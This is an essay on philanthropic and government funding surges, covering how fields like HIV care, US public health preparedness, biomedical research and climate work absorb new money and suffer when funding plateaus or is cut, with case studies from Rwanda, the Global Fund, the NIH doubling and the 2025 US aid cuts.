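A post in the Center for Global Development's series *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) makes the same argument to donors with AI fortunes. It urges them to fund partnerships with countries' health services, and criticises the rest of the series for concentrating on which treatments and programmes to buy.

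### How Rwanda used HIV money for general care

Rwanda is the best-known case of a government using HIV money for wider purposes. The 1994 genocide destroyed its health service, and nearly 80% of its doctors died or fled. The first large HIV grants began arriving in 2002 and included $30.5 million from the World Bank, $34 million from the Global Fund and $39 million from PEPFAR.

Much as England would have predicted, NGOs duplicated one another's services in the early years, and some reported to their donors without telling the Rwandan government anything (Nsanzimana, Prabhu and colleagues, 2015, *Improving health outcomes through concurrent HIV program scale-up and health system development*). In 2005 a team led by the national HIV programme began to coordinate them. The government's policy was to offer HIV care through existing clinics and avoid a parallel system, according to *Transitioning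 to Country Ownership of HIV Programs in Rwanda*.

Some of the money also paid for things that had little to do with HIV. The Global Fund covered health insurance premiums for the poorest 16% of Rwandans, who could then see a nurse about malaria or a difficult pregnancy. By 2012, 97% of health facilities offered HIV testing and 89% offered treatment, so HIV care had largely become part of routine health services.

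*A Controlled Study of Funding for Human Immunodeficiency Virus/Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (Shepard, Zeng and colleagues, 2012) tested how HIV funding affected other patients. It compared 25 rural health centres that began HIV treatment between 2002 and 2006 with 25 that offered no HIV services, matched by ownership, local income and how the government paid them. The table shows averages per centre for some non-HIV services.

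| Average per health centre, 2002–03 to 2006–07 | No HIV services | Began HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff working on other services | 9.5 → 13.5 | 13.7 → 17.0 |
| Doses of tuberculosis vaccine | 736 → 613 | 959 → 919 |
| Doses of measles vaccine | 588 → 615 | 793 → 859 |
| Treatment visits, children under 5 | 1,794 → 3,040 | 2,179 → 4,023 |
| Child growth checks | 4,156 → 4,189 | 2,652 → 5,044 |
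| Hospital admissions | 598 → 548 | 828 → 807 |

After adjustment for other differences, seven of the nine services measured did better at centres that had begun HIV treatment, though only the result for tuberculosis vaccine, a gain of about 10%, came close to statistical significance. HIV treatment did draw staff from other work, leaving centres with 2.7 fewer people on other services than they would otherwise have had and 3.3 more on HIV. Other services may have held up because staff counted as HIV workers also saw other patients.

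The study included only 50 centres, so it could easily have missed some harm. Its adjusted estimate was that hospital admissions fell by roughly a quarter, and even that was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The seven good results out of nine are also weaker evidence than seven separate findings would be, because the same child often receives several of the vaccines.

Glassman and Silverman (2012), of the Center for Global Development, objected that nobody had assigned HIV treatment to centres at random, so donors may have picked centres that were already improving. The table lends some support to this objection, since the centres that began HIV treatment started with 44% more staff on other services. Shepard and colleagues compared changes over time, which accounts for some centres being consistently larger but not for some growing faster anyway. *Integrating HIV clinical services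 into primary health care in Rwanda* (2009) had also found no decline in children's or reproductive health services after facilities introduced HIV care, but it compared facilities only with their own past, during a period when Rwanda was reforming the whole health service.

Glassman and Silverman also doubted that the result applied elsewhere, since Rwanda's government ranked seventh of 45 in sub-Saharan Africa for effectiveness. Less than 5% of PEPFAR's money for Rwanda in 2008 went through national institutions. The rest went to contractors, most of them American NGOs and universities. The study covers what happened inside ordinary health centres but not the contractors' effects on the wider health system.

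Such benefits probably don't always require a competent government. In Kampala, HIV projects at city clinics increased tuberculosis care, vaccination and malaria treatment for children, according to *The effects of an HIV project on HIV and non-HIV services*. In both Rwanda and Kampala, the HIV work took place inside clinics that already served everyone. But Rwanda still depended on foreign donors, who by 2014 paid 80% of the nearly $200 million a year that its HIV programmes cost.

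### Twenty years of American preparedness grants

The Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants in the United States show how a basic function fares between emergencies. They began in 2002, after the anthrax letters, and pay for laboratory testing, disease tracking, emergency planning and the staff who do this work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, gives them to 62 health departments, which cover all 50 states, four large cities and counties, and eight territories and associated states.

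Congress provided $918 million for the grants in the 2003 fiscal year and $735 million in 2023, a cut of about half after inflation (Trust for America's Health, 2023). The decline began early. Alabama's grant, for example, fell from $15.6 million in 2003 to $13.0 million in 2007, according to the CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. National funding rose from $715 million in 2022 to $735 million in 2023, a little over $2 per American, and has stayed at that level through 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026). Even after COVID-19, annual funding is about a fifth below its 2003 level before adjusting for inflation, and inflation has reduced its value each year since 2023.

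Vaccines and drugs have done better. McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026), in *Ready or Not*, list what Congress provided for 2026.

| Programme | What it mainly pays for | Amount, fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority | Developing vaccines, drugs and tests | $1.1bn |
| Strategic National Stockpile | Storing emergency medical supplies | $1.0bn |
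| Project BioShield | Buying new vaccines and drugs | $850m |
| PHEP grants | State and local health departments | $735m |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | Hospitals' readiness for emergencies | $307m |

The three programmes for medical products received $2.95 billion, nearly three times as much as the two for health departments and hospitals. The hospital programme has lost almost two-thirds of its value to cuts and inflation, according to Trust for America's Health. Products can reasonably receive more because developing a vaccine is expensive, but stockpiled doses protect people only if someone detects the outbreak, decides who needs them and gives the injections. A vaccine contract also has a supplier who will push for its renewal, and it produces doses that officials can count.

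Trust for America's Health blames years of shrinking budgets for part of America's poor response to COVID-19. It is a campaigning organisation that wants $1 billion a year for the PHEP grants, so it has a reason to describe the system as weak. It may be right, but nobody can easily show how many deaths another $200 million a year would have prevented, which is also why the money is hard to get.

### What the COVID surge paid for

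Emergency money did fund basic capacity during the pandemic. In 2022 the CDC launched the Public Health Infrastructure Grant, which lets health departments hire staff, improve their management and replace old data systems without tying the work to one disease. *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (McKillop and Lieberman, 2024) reports that the CDC had awarded $4.35 billion by January 2024 and expected to award about $5 billion over five years. At about $1 billion a year, the programme was larger than the Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants.

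But most of this money had an end date. More than $3.8 billion of it expires in the 2027 fiscal year, while the regular annual budget for public health infrastructure was $350 million in 2024. A five-year grant can pay for a new computer system, but the system will still need technicians in the sixth year. The mismatch is clearest in the genetic sequencing of viruses, where Congress gave the CDC's programme more than $1.7 billion in 2021, over 40 times its regular annual budget of $40 million.

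Broader funding figures show the same pattern. Public health received 4.7% of American health spending in 2022 but only about 3% in 2024, although the two figures may use slightly different definitions. The CDC's regular budget grew by only 4% after inflation between 2015 and 2024, despite the worst pandemic in a century. That slightly understates the growth in funding for its other work, because the national stockpile moved to another agency's budget in 2019.

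Congress also tried to protect basic public health work by creating a dedicated fund, the Prevention and Public Health Fund, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The fund was supposed to reach $2 billion a year by 2015, but legislators kept taking money from it to pay for other things. By McKillop and Lieberman's count, the cuts will total $12.95 billion between 2013 and 2029, and the fund will now reach $2 billion a year in 2030 at the earliest. A permanent, general-purpose fund is easy to cut because few people know they benefit from it.

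Disease-specific budgets are safer, but they leave gaps. Trust for America's Health (2024) argues that shared staff and data systems have had little steady investment because so much public health money is for particular diseases or outbreaks. Puthiery Va, who runs Maine's public health agency, told McKillop and colleagues that money not tied to a particular disease was especially valuable, and that uncertain funding made it hard to plan at all.

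A public health agency can lose capacity even when its budget is steady, because passing a budget does not bring back experienced people who know how to manage a grant or investigate an outbreak. Congress kept the CDC's funding almost flat for 2026, but the agency had about 3,600 fewer staff (roughly 28%) in May 2026 than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

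General capacity has proved useful in emergencies that its funders did not have in mind. The federal government built a data platform for COVID-19 that now combines more than 300 sources, and officials have since used it for mpox. Washington State used PHEP money to plan how to move medical supplies in an emergency, and in the 2023 wildfire season it delivered air cleaners to local health agencies and tribes within 24 hours of an order. An advocate for the programme chose these successes, and nobody has compared them with outcomes in states that planned less. They still show why a fund limited to one threat tends to undervalue such work, since an accounting of pandemic preparedness would leave out the wildfire benefits.

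### Neglected technologies and places in climate philanthropy

Climate philanthropy neglects some technologies that few campaigners find attractive. Of the American grant money that Nisbet classified for 2011 to 2015, a quarter went to renewable energy and efficiency, and about 0.2% went to carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a factory or power station and buries it. Yet clean electricity cannot remove all emissions from cement plants, because the limestone they heat releases carbon dioxide.

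Extra money should achieve more where funding is scarce, provided that someone capable is ready to use it. A $1 million grant would have nearly doubled the foundations' five-year spending on carbon capture but added less than 1% to their spending on renewables and efficiency. However, a technology's small share of philanthropy does not by itself show that a grant would achieve more there. Governments and companies also pay for carbon capture, and some funders avoid it because they expect it to prolong the use of coal and gas.

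The second climate surge could have increased spending on neglected work even if funders had kept giving it the same tiny share of their grants. In 2023, 0.2% of foundations' grants for cutting emissions would have been nearly $10 million, compared with about $260,000 a year in Nisbet's data. This comparison is only an illustration, because the two sets of grants cover different foundations and countries.

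Growth in total funding has done less to correct the geographic imbalance. Although *Design to Win* made China and India priorities, much of the money still stayed in the United States and Europe after the second surge. Most large foundations are based there, and their staff can most easily check on the groups they fund there.

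## How fast a field can use new money

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a given period before the value of extra money falls sharply. It depends on people who can run projects, people who can judge which projects deserve money, organisations that can employ staff and keep accounts, and ways of learning what works. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest. If a field has many able researchers but only two grantmakers, it will fund the researchers slowly or carelessly. Checking on distant grantees also takes staff time, and a foundation can double its grants without doubling the staff who do this. A field that never measures its results can spend fast for years on something that doesn't work, as PEPFAR may have done with abstinence programmes.

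Foreign aid donors faced this question in the early 2000s, when the United States was planning the Millennium Challenge Account, a new fund for well-governed poor countries. In *The Millennium Challenge Account*, Clemens and Radelet (2005) looked back at countries that would have been candidates for such a fund in the 1970s. Those countries had used aid well, but they had received stable, moderately large amounts for decades. Clemens and Radelet thought it was probably wishful thinking to expect a few years of heavy spending to set off rapid development. Their evidence shows that steady aid worked in those countries, but not that a faster increase would have failed.

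### A model of growth

Suppose the amount a field can spend well grows by at most a fraction g each year. After t years it can spend at most (1 + g)^t times its starting amount well, so reaching k times that amount takes at least ln(k)/ln(1 + g) years.

| Fastest growth without a sharp loss of value (g) | Years to double | Years to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 5.7 |
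| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 |

These growth rates are illustrative, but the time it takes to train managers, for example, might limit growth. If each experienced manager can train one newcomer every two years, and nobody leaves, the number of managers doubles every two years. In that case, g is about 41%, and a tenfold rise takes 6.6 years.

Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and donors suddenly offer it $1 billion a year. If g is 50%, the field can use $150 million well in the first year and $225 million in the second. Over five years, it can use about $2 billion of the $5 billion on offer well. Donors can either spend the other $3 billion to much less effect or keep it, and keeping it may be better.

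The model holds g constant, which is probably wrong both early and late in a field's growth. A field that has been short of money usually has good proposals that nobody would fund, so it can grow quickly at first. Growth may slow later, once the field has hired the people who were easiest to find. The model also has a sharp limit, while in practice each extra dollar probably buys a little less than the one before.

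Some kinds of spending need few extra people. A health ministry can order ten times as many HIV drugs without ten times as many purchasing officers, although someone still has to test and follow up the patients. Cash transfers to poor households need even less skilled labour per dollar.

A field can also hire from other sectors, as biodefence probably did from the rest of microbiology. NIAID's biodefence budget rose almost 28-fold between 2001 and 2003. A budget that doubled every year would take nearly five years to grow that much, though budgets can grow much faster than the ability to spend them well.

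### The Global Fund's first years

The Global Fund approved its first grants in April 2002, three months after it opened and before it had designed a system for managing them. By the end of 2003 it had committed $2.1 billion to 227 grants and paid out $232 million, or 11%, according to the Global Fund's *Annual Report 2003* (2004). It had about 80 staff. Aidspan (2003), a newsletter that monitored the Fund, attributed the early delays to an extreme shortage of staff and the need to invent procedures. Seventeen months after approving the 68 first-round grants, the Fund had paid nothing on 14 of them.

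The Global Fund's *Investing in the Future* (2005) describes the situation in January 2005. All amounts cover the first two years of each grant.

| Round | Approved by the board | Amount approved | In signed agreements | Paid out | Paid out, share of amount approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2002 | $558m | $545m | $372m | 67% |
| 2 | January 2003 | $859m | $794m | $339m | 39% |
| 3 | October 2003 | $639m | $477m | $141m | 22% |
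| 4 | June 2004 | $1,039m | $70m | $19m | 2% |
| All | | $3,094m | $1,884m | $871m | 28% |

For the amount paid out in the second round, the table uses $339 million, which is calculated from the Fund's own total. The Fund printed $479 million, but that would bring the total to about $1.01 billion, higher than the total it reported.

Much of the gap between approvals and payments was expected, because the grants were meant to last two years or more and the fourth round, a third of the money, was only seven months old. The Fund compared the share of each grant it had paid with the share of the two years that had passed, and both averaged about 49%. But this comparison understates delay, because it counts time from when the Fund signed each agreement rather than from approval, and it leaves out grants that had received nothing. The first round, a better test, still had a third of its money unpaid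 nearly three years after the board approved two years of funding.

Some of the delay arose because the Fund signed early agreements before it had finished checking whether recipients could manage money and buy supplies. It then found weaknesses that recipients had to fix before they could start work. From the third round it gave agreements more attention before signing them, and it eventually required the checks to be complete first. The Fund's managers also found that a few troubled grants took up most of their time, so in May 2004 the Fund created a separate unit to help slow-moving grants. A staffing review recommended increasing the number of posts from 118 to as many as 150 in 2005.

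The recipients had shortages too. GAO's *Global Health* (2005) reports that in Indonesia, the Global Fund's local agent asked the recipient to rework its plans seven times before recommending payment. Kenya's finance ministry lacked trained staff to pass the money on. Recipients in Thailand dealt with four different grant managers at the Fund, which made it hard to get consistent guidance.

Earlier investment helped Indonesia and Zambia by building part of their capacity to use new money in advance. The Dutch government had trained tuberculosis workers in Indonesia's provinces between 2000 and 2003, which made it easier to find patients once the Fund's grant arrived. Zambia already had a pooled health fund that could send money quickly to more than 70 districts.

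Low-income countries tended to draw down their early grants faster than richer countries, and politically stable countries tended to do so faster than less stable ones. Among 130 early grants, GAO found no significant link between the share paid out and the grant's size, the disease it targeted or the type of recipient. These results are evidence against the idea that the poorest countries cannot use large grants, but they measure how fast recipients drew down the money, not how well they spent it.

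The Fund was less able to tell good spending from bad. It had promised to pay according to results, but GAO examined 38 grants and found that the Fund had not recorded why their results justified further payments. Some recipients had reported meeting few of their targets, and many monitored results too poorly for their figures to be reliable. By April 2005, 36 grants had come up for renewal. The board had approved 20 outright and 13 with conditions, refused one and was still considering two. It may have refused so few because the grants were good, or because the Fund lacked the evidence to refuse more.

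Payments did speed up. Between the end of 2003 and January 2005, the Fund paid out about $640 million, nearly three times as much as in its first two years. Five years after its founding, it had approved $6.8 billion and paid out over $3 billion, according to Radelet and Siddiqi (2007). Drugs and other goods made up about half of grant spending, which probably helped speed up payments, although slow purchasing was the most common bottleneck the Fund found. The Global Fund (2005) reported that by August 2005, the 74 grants that had run for at least 18 months had together beaten every target except the one for handing out mosquito nets.

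Recipients still normally spend slowly early in a grant. The Global Fund's *Financial Performance* (2025) puts recipients' spending at 69% of budget in June 2025, below a target of 80% but in line with earlier funding cycles at the same stage. In the previous cycle, recipients eventually spent 91%. A donor who looked only at the second year of a grant would underestimate how much the recipient could use.

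### The suspension in Uganda

In August 2005 the Global Fund suspended all five of its grants to Uganda, which covered HIV, malaria and tuberculosis. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had reviewed one of the HIV grants and found serious mismanagement in the health ministry office that ran all five. The Fund told Uganda's finance ministry to plan a new structure by the end of October and close the office. It promised to keep funding life-saving treatment and prevention supplies such as condoms in the meantime.

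Sending every grant through one office saves time because the donor has only one set of accounts to check. But in Uganda, one office's failure stopped $201 million of work on three diseases. Rapid growth may not have caused the mismanagement, since small and slow programmes have corrupt or careless managers too. But an office that takes on five large grants within a few years has little chance to find its mistakes before they do serious damage.

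Because the Global Fund paid in instalments, it had paid out only $45.4 million of the $201 million when the review came in, and it still controlled the rest. Some of the slowness that critics complained about therefore also limited its losses.

### Requests to the Pandemic Fund

Donors set up the Pandemic Fund after COVID-19 to pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries. In February 2023 it invited expressions of interest in $300 million of funding and received 650, which asked for more than $7 billion, about 24 times the amount available (Pandemic Fund, 2023). It awarded $338 million in that round and described the final call for proposals as eight times oversubscribed. The amount requested therefore fell by roughly two-thirds once applicants had to write full proposals.

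The Pandemic Fund awarded $547 million in its second round, including about $129 million that its board had approved early for ten countries affected by mpox (World Bank, *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*). After three rounds, it had awarded a total of $1.4 billion, and countries had asked for more than six times the money available (Pandemic Fund, *2nd Progress Report Executive Summary*, 2026).

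These ratios are evidence that countries want money, but not that they can use it. An expression of interest takes little effort to write, and an applicant who expects heavy competition has reason to apply for several projects. The amount of money that has reached projects is a better guide to how much countries can use. The grants came with promises of more than $10 billion from other sources, including $4.0 billion from the recipient countries. The Pandemic Fund reports that by mid-2025, projects from the first two rounds had received 45% of the promised international money but only 21.5% of the countries' own share. Many of these projects were less than a year old, so the low figures may partly reflect their age, as in the Global Fund's early rounds. They are still a reason not to count promised money as crowding in until somebody has spent it.

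The grants also pay to expand capacity. Projects reported training 2,402 field epidemiologists and 3,298 laboratory technicians. If those people stay in their jobs, the same countries should be able to use the next grant faster, but the Pandemic Fund has not yet shown how many have stayed.

### The Bezos Earth Fund's first grants

A donor with few staff can move money quickly by choosing large organisations. The Bezos Earth Fund made its first $791 million in grants nine months after it was announced. GeekWire reported that five big American environmental groups, including the Nature Conservancy and the Environmental Defense Fund, got $100 million each, and eleven others got between $5 million and $50 million. The five received 63% of the money.

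This approach eases two of the shortages. Making sixteen grants takes far fewer judgements than making several hundred, and a big group already has accountants and a personnel department. But the approach does little to create new organisations, and it favours whatever the established ones already do. American climate philanthropy had taken much the same approach before the carbon cap failed.

The Earth Fund's next grants were smaller. In 2021 it pledged $203.7 million, of which it paid $73.7 million immediately to twelve organisations. That December it announced 44 grants worth $443 million, including $130 million for environmental justice work that was apparently the rest of the earlier pledge. The average grant in the December round was about $10 million, compared with $49 million in the first round. Altogether, the fund announced about $1.3 billion in the 22 months after Bezos promised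 $10 billion. At that pace, the money would last about fourteen years. The fund may have wanted to go slower, so its pace does not show how much the climate field could have absorbed.

### What happened to MacKenzie Scott's grantees

The best evidence that organisations can handle sudden wealth comes from MacKenzie Scott's gifts. In five years she gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. Many did not know the money was coming, and they could spend it on anything, at any speed.

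The Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies and advises donors, followed these organisations for three years. Its final report, *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), draws on a survey sent to more than 1,900 recipients in the summer of 2024. Leaders of 813 organisations replied, a response rate of 43%. The median organisation had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million. The median gift was $5 million, and the typical gift equalled 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

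| Subject of the question | Leaders' answers |
|---|---|
| Challenges in receiving or using the gift | None 81%, minor 17%, major 2% |
| Effect on fundraising | Easier 50%, none 38%, harder 13% |
| Expected difficulty in covering continuing costs | None or a little 54%, some 21%, a lot 7%, unsure or not applicable 19% |

Nearly 90% reported no negative consequences. Only 7% said that another funder had told them it was leaving because of Scott's gift, although roughly three in ten were not confident that they had kept all their funders. There is little direct evidence on how private donors react to one another, but these results suggest that most stay. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues note that studies of large unrestricted grants from the Ford Foundation and the Ballmer Group had similar results.

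Tax filings support part of this. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's spending had grown by nearly 50%, compared with about 25% at organisations with similar budgets, subjects and sources of income that got nothing from Scott. Recipients also had enough reserves to cover about twice as many months of expenses. But Scott's team had looked for stable finances, good results and experienced leaders, so the organisations it chose might have grown faster even without the money.

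The survey has more serious limits. Leaders were judging their own decisions, and they had reason to speak well of a donor who might give again. The researchers could not test whether organisations in trouble were less likely to reply. If a fifth of those that did not reply had major problems, the true rate would be about 12%, six times the rate in the survey. The Center had also received $10 million from Scott, although it paid for this study with other donors' money. Organisations responded between a few months and four years after the gifts, too early for some to have run out of money.

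Even if the answers are accurate, they are weak evidence about very fast growth, because most recipients grew slowly. Those given money in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of it by mid-2024. The median gift that year was $8 million and the median budget $9 million, so a typical recipient was adding about $1.3 million a year, or a seventh of its budget. The rise of nearly 50% in total spending is no more than about 22% a year. At that rate, growing tenfold would take more than eleven years. Scott set no deadline, and the recipients used that freedom to stay within their absorptive capacity.

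Scott's gifts also went to schools, clinics, advocacy groups and many other kinds of organisation, which could recruit from a very large workforce. If fifty organisations in a small field all received such gifts in the same year, they would compete for the same few hundred people. Each might report in a survey of recipients that its own hiring had gone well, but the survey would leave out the organisations that had lost those staff unless they had received gifts too.

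## What happens when attention and money leave

Most of MacKenzie Scott's grantees spent their gifts slowly, so they had reserves. A field that spends new money as fast as it arrives has none, and it can get into trouble when funding stops growing, even if it isn't cut.

### Why a flat budget can feel like a cut

Suppose a funder makes four-year grants that each cost 1 unit a year. With a steady budget of 100 units a year, the funder replaces the 25 grants that end each year. The budget then rises by 20 units a year for two years and stays at 140.

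| Year | Budget | Grants ending | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 120 | 25 | 45 |
| 2 | 140 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 140 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 140 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 140 | 45 | 45 |

In years 1 and 2, the funder can replace the 25 grants that end and add 20 more. In year 3 it can only replace the grants that end, so new grants fall by 44%, from 45 to 25, even though the budget is the largest it has ever been. People who joined the field because grants had become easy to get now compete with more applicants for the same number of new grants as before the surge. New grants recover in year 5, when the first large batch ends. Unless the funder changes something, it will keep alternating between two years of 45 new grants and two years of 25.

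The funder could have avoided the drop by making 35 new grants every year from year 1. It would then have spent 110, 120, 130 and 140 units, and saved 40 along the way. But it would have had to turn down good applicants while holding unspent money, and a government agency often loses whatever it does not spend by the end of the year.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

In 1998 a bipartisan US coalition wanted to double the NIH's budget over ten years. The government did it in five, raising the budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion by 2003. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and then stopped. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) tracks the NIH's main grants for individual scientists and their teams. The table covers new projects.

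| Year | Applications | Grants awarded | Success rate | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 |

Between 2003 and 2006 the number of new NIH grants fell by 20% while the budget rose by about 5% before inflation. Applications rose by 18%, so an applicant's chance of success fell by a third. In 2006 the NIH made only 4% more new grants than in 1997, on a budget about twice as large. The grant cycle explains part of this, as do inflation and the size of the average grant, which had grown by two-thirds since 1997.

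Scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often. In 2003, about half of the successful applicants for new projects won funding with their original proposal, but by 2006 only 32% did. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by a year. Their colleagues also had to review the extra applications.

Grants to established scientists, whom the NIH had funded before, fell by 18%, almost as much as the 20% fall for first-time winners. Researchers too junior to apply for grants were in the worst position. Senior scientists run biomedical laboratories, but graduate students and postdocs (researchers with a doctorate and a temporary job) do most of the experiments. During the doubling, the number of postdocs rose quickly while the number of people running laboratories barely changed.

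Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with a standard model of investment, in which the number of researchers this year equals this year's newcomers plus the researchers who stayed from last year. A field with 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow to 1,500 in five equal yearly steps, it needs 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. After that it needs only 75 a year, so openings for newcomers fall by 56% even though all the new jobs still exist.

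The shortage of permanent jobs began before the NIH's budget doubled. There was about one postdoc for every two tenured life scientists in 1987 and about three for every four in 1999, when the doubling had barely begun. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but at most 20–30% of those in the 2000s could expect posts in academic research. The NIH missed the chance to use the extra money to improve postdocs' prospects.

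It is also unclear how much additional science the money bought. Freeman and Van Reenen cite evidence that American laboratories' output of biomedical papers grew steadily after 1999, with no visible jump. But paper counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. The case for slower growth rests mostly on the model, which assumes that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. This assumption is plausible for work that depends on trained people.

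The trouble lasted well over a decade. In *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014) estimated that the NIH's resources were at least 25% lower in real terms than in 2003. One of the four authors, Harold Varmus, had run the NIH when the doubling of its budget began. The paper blamed a belief, held since the Second World War, that biomedical research would always grow. Universities had hired scientists whose salaries depended on grants, and had borrowed to put up buildings because they could charge part of the debt to the government. Each successful laboratory also trained far more scientists than were needed to replace its head.

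Alberts and colleagues argue that poor prospects didn't discourage people from entering biomedicine, as they eventually would in most professions, because the work was attractive in itself and American laboratories could recruit abroad. Those who stayed competed so hard that they avoided risky ideas. The NIH's budget was flat until 2015, according to *Research Funding*, and rose again in 2016.

### HIV after the growth years

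Donors' funding for HIV also levelled off from about 2010, but with much better results. Treatment reached 24% of people with HIV in 2010 and 77% in 2024, and annual deaths fell from 1.3 million to 600,000, according to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026). The number of people on treatment roughly quadrupled, while funding from all sources grew by only 20%. Cheap generic drugs and recipient countries' own spending made this possible. A flat budget did far less damage to HIV treatment than to the NIH because the cost of treating someone for a year fell, while the cost of an NIH grant rose every year.

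New programmes were more exposed. On 22 November 2011, a year after its disappointing replenishment, the Global Fund's board cancelled Round 11, its next round of grants. The Fund blamed budget problems in some donor countries and low interest rates, according to KFF's *Global Fund Cancels Round 11 Grants, Approves New Strategy And Organization Plan*. Some donors had also failed to pay. HIV i-Base's *Analysis of why the Global Fund cancelled Round 11* notes that Italy had delivered none of the $347 million it had promised earlier. A late revision turned a forecast shortfall of $0.6 billion into a surplus of the same size, but the Fund needed that money for grants it had already approved.

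The Global Fund's *Modification of Grant Renewals and Transition to New Funding* (2011) set up a temporary scheme to continue essential prevention, treatment and care for existing grantees. Countries that wanted to start new work had to wait until the 2014–2016 period, according to HIV i-Base's *Global Fund cancels Round 11 and introduces new rules for grant renewals*. Protecting existing patients was the right priority, but other work suffered. In interviews described in Aidspan's *Reports Document Adverse Impacts of Cancelling Round 11*, civil society groups all said that organisations in their networks had cut programmes, dismissed staff or closed.

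### The American cuts of 2025

In January 2025 the new US administration froze foreign aid. A waiver soon allowed HIV treatment to resume but left out most prevention. The administration later cancelled many HIV projects and abolished the US Agency for International Development, which had run a large part of PEPFAR. A provider in Zimbabwe told UN News that staff lost their jobs overnight while the medicines stayed on the shelves, and that his organisation's rate of finding new cases fell by more than half (Global Issues' *Global HIV response facing worst setback in decades, UNAIDS warns* (2025)).

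International funding for HIV fell 18%, from $8.8 billion in 2024 to $7.3 billion in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). Total funding fell only 6% because countries affected by HIV spent more of their own money, according to The Financial Express's *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%*. (KFF gives 18% for the total as well, but this doesn't match UNAIDS's totals of $18.7 billion in 2024 and $17.6 billion in 2025.) Domestic funding rose 4%, according to Citizen Digital's *Global HIV funding slashed by a fifth last year*. The increase replaced roughly a quarter of the lost aid, and some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

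HIV treatment held up well. At the end of 2025, 32.1 million people were receiving it, up 2.7% from a year earlier, compared with the usual increase of about 4%. Think Global Health's *As Defunded HIV Programs Thin, Uneven Resilience Emerges* reports that PEPFAR supported 20.3 million of them between July and September, compared with 20.4 million a year before. The Herald's *US figures suggest HIV aid was maintained* (2026) reports that the number receiving treatment directly from PEPFAR fell from 19.4 million to 17.4 million.

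Those figures describe the end of a chaotic year. According to KFF's *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data*, the State Department at first published PEPFAR's results only for July to September and withheld the three earlier quarters, citing problems with the data. An analysis by the Center for Global Development that includes the middle of the year found that reported treatment fell by more than 10% in twelve countries and by over half in Lesotho, then recovered almost everywhere. Some of the drop may reflect missing reports rather than missed treatment, since the people who compiled the reports were also losing their jobs.

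Other services did worse, as the table shows.

| Service | Where | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | Worldwide | +2.7% |
| New treatment starts | 8 countries, national data | −9% |
| Condoms distributed | Worldwide | −10% |
| HIV tests | 8 countries, national data | −12% |
| HIV tests | PEPFAR, July to September | −21% |
| Tests for advanced HIV disease | 6 countries | −35% |
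| Male circumcisions, which lower men's risk of infection | Priority countries | −53% |

The national figures come from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as reported in Collins's *CHAI reports impact of cuts in HIV, CD4 and viral load testing*. The figures on condoms, circumcision and advanced disease come from the latest UNAIDS report, as summarised in Global Issues' *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (2026). About 446,000 fewer people received PrEP, drugs that prevent HIV infection. PrEP use fell by 59% among sex workers and 58% among people who inject drugs, but by 17% among gay men and other men who have sex with men.

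The State Department disputes that this reflects damage. It said fewer positive tests were a sign of progress against the epidemic, and more than 3 million people had moved to treatment run by their own governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims*. Testing data from the Center for Global Development allow a rough check of the first claim. The number of people PEPFAR tested fell from 21.9 million to 17.2 million and new diagnoses fell from 385,000 to 307,000, so the share testing positive was about 1.8% in both years. If the epidemic had shrunk enough to explain the fall in diagnoses, that share should have dropped too, unless PEPFAR had become much better at choosing whom to test.

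The department's point about transfers is stronger, because PEPFAR's figures leave out tests that governments took over. The national data still show a fall in testing, though a smaller one, and the figures for people starting treatment also show a fall.

Community groups lost the most. They often run clinics and outreach for people who avoid public hospitals because they fear abuse or arrest. UNAIDS cites a survey of 79 such groups in 47 countries, which found that services for gay men had fallen by 85% and services for sex workers by 82%. Groups in trouble may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the average loss could be smaller. According to UNAIDS, governments tend to fund these groups last, so few had another source of money when the donors left.

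### The deaths that nobody can count yet

Despite all this, estimated infections and deaths fell in 2025 to 1.2 million and 570,000, their lowest levels in more than thirty years. This is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Someone who misses a test may not become seriously ill for years, and countries cannot measure new infections as they happen. The estimate for deaths also runs from 440,000 to 740,000, a range wide enough to hide tens of thousands of extra deaths.

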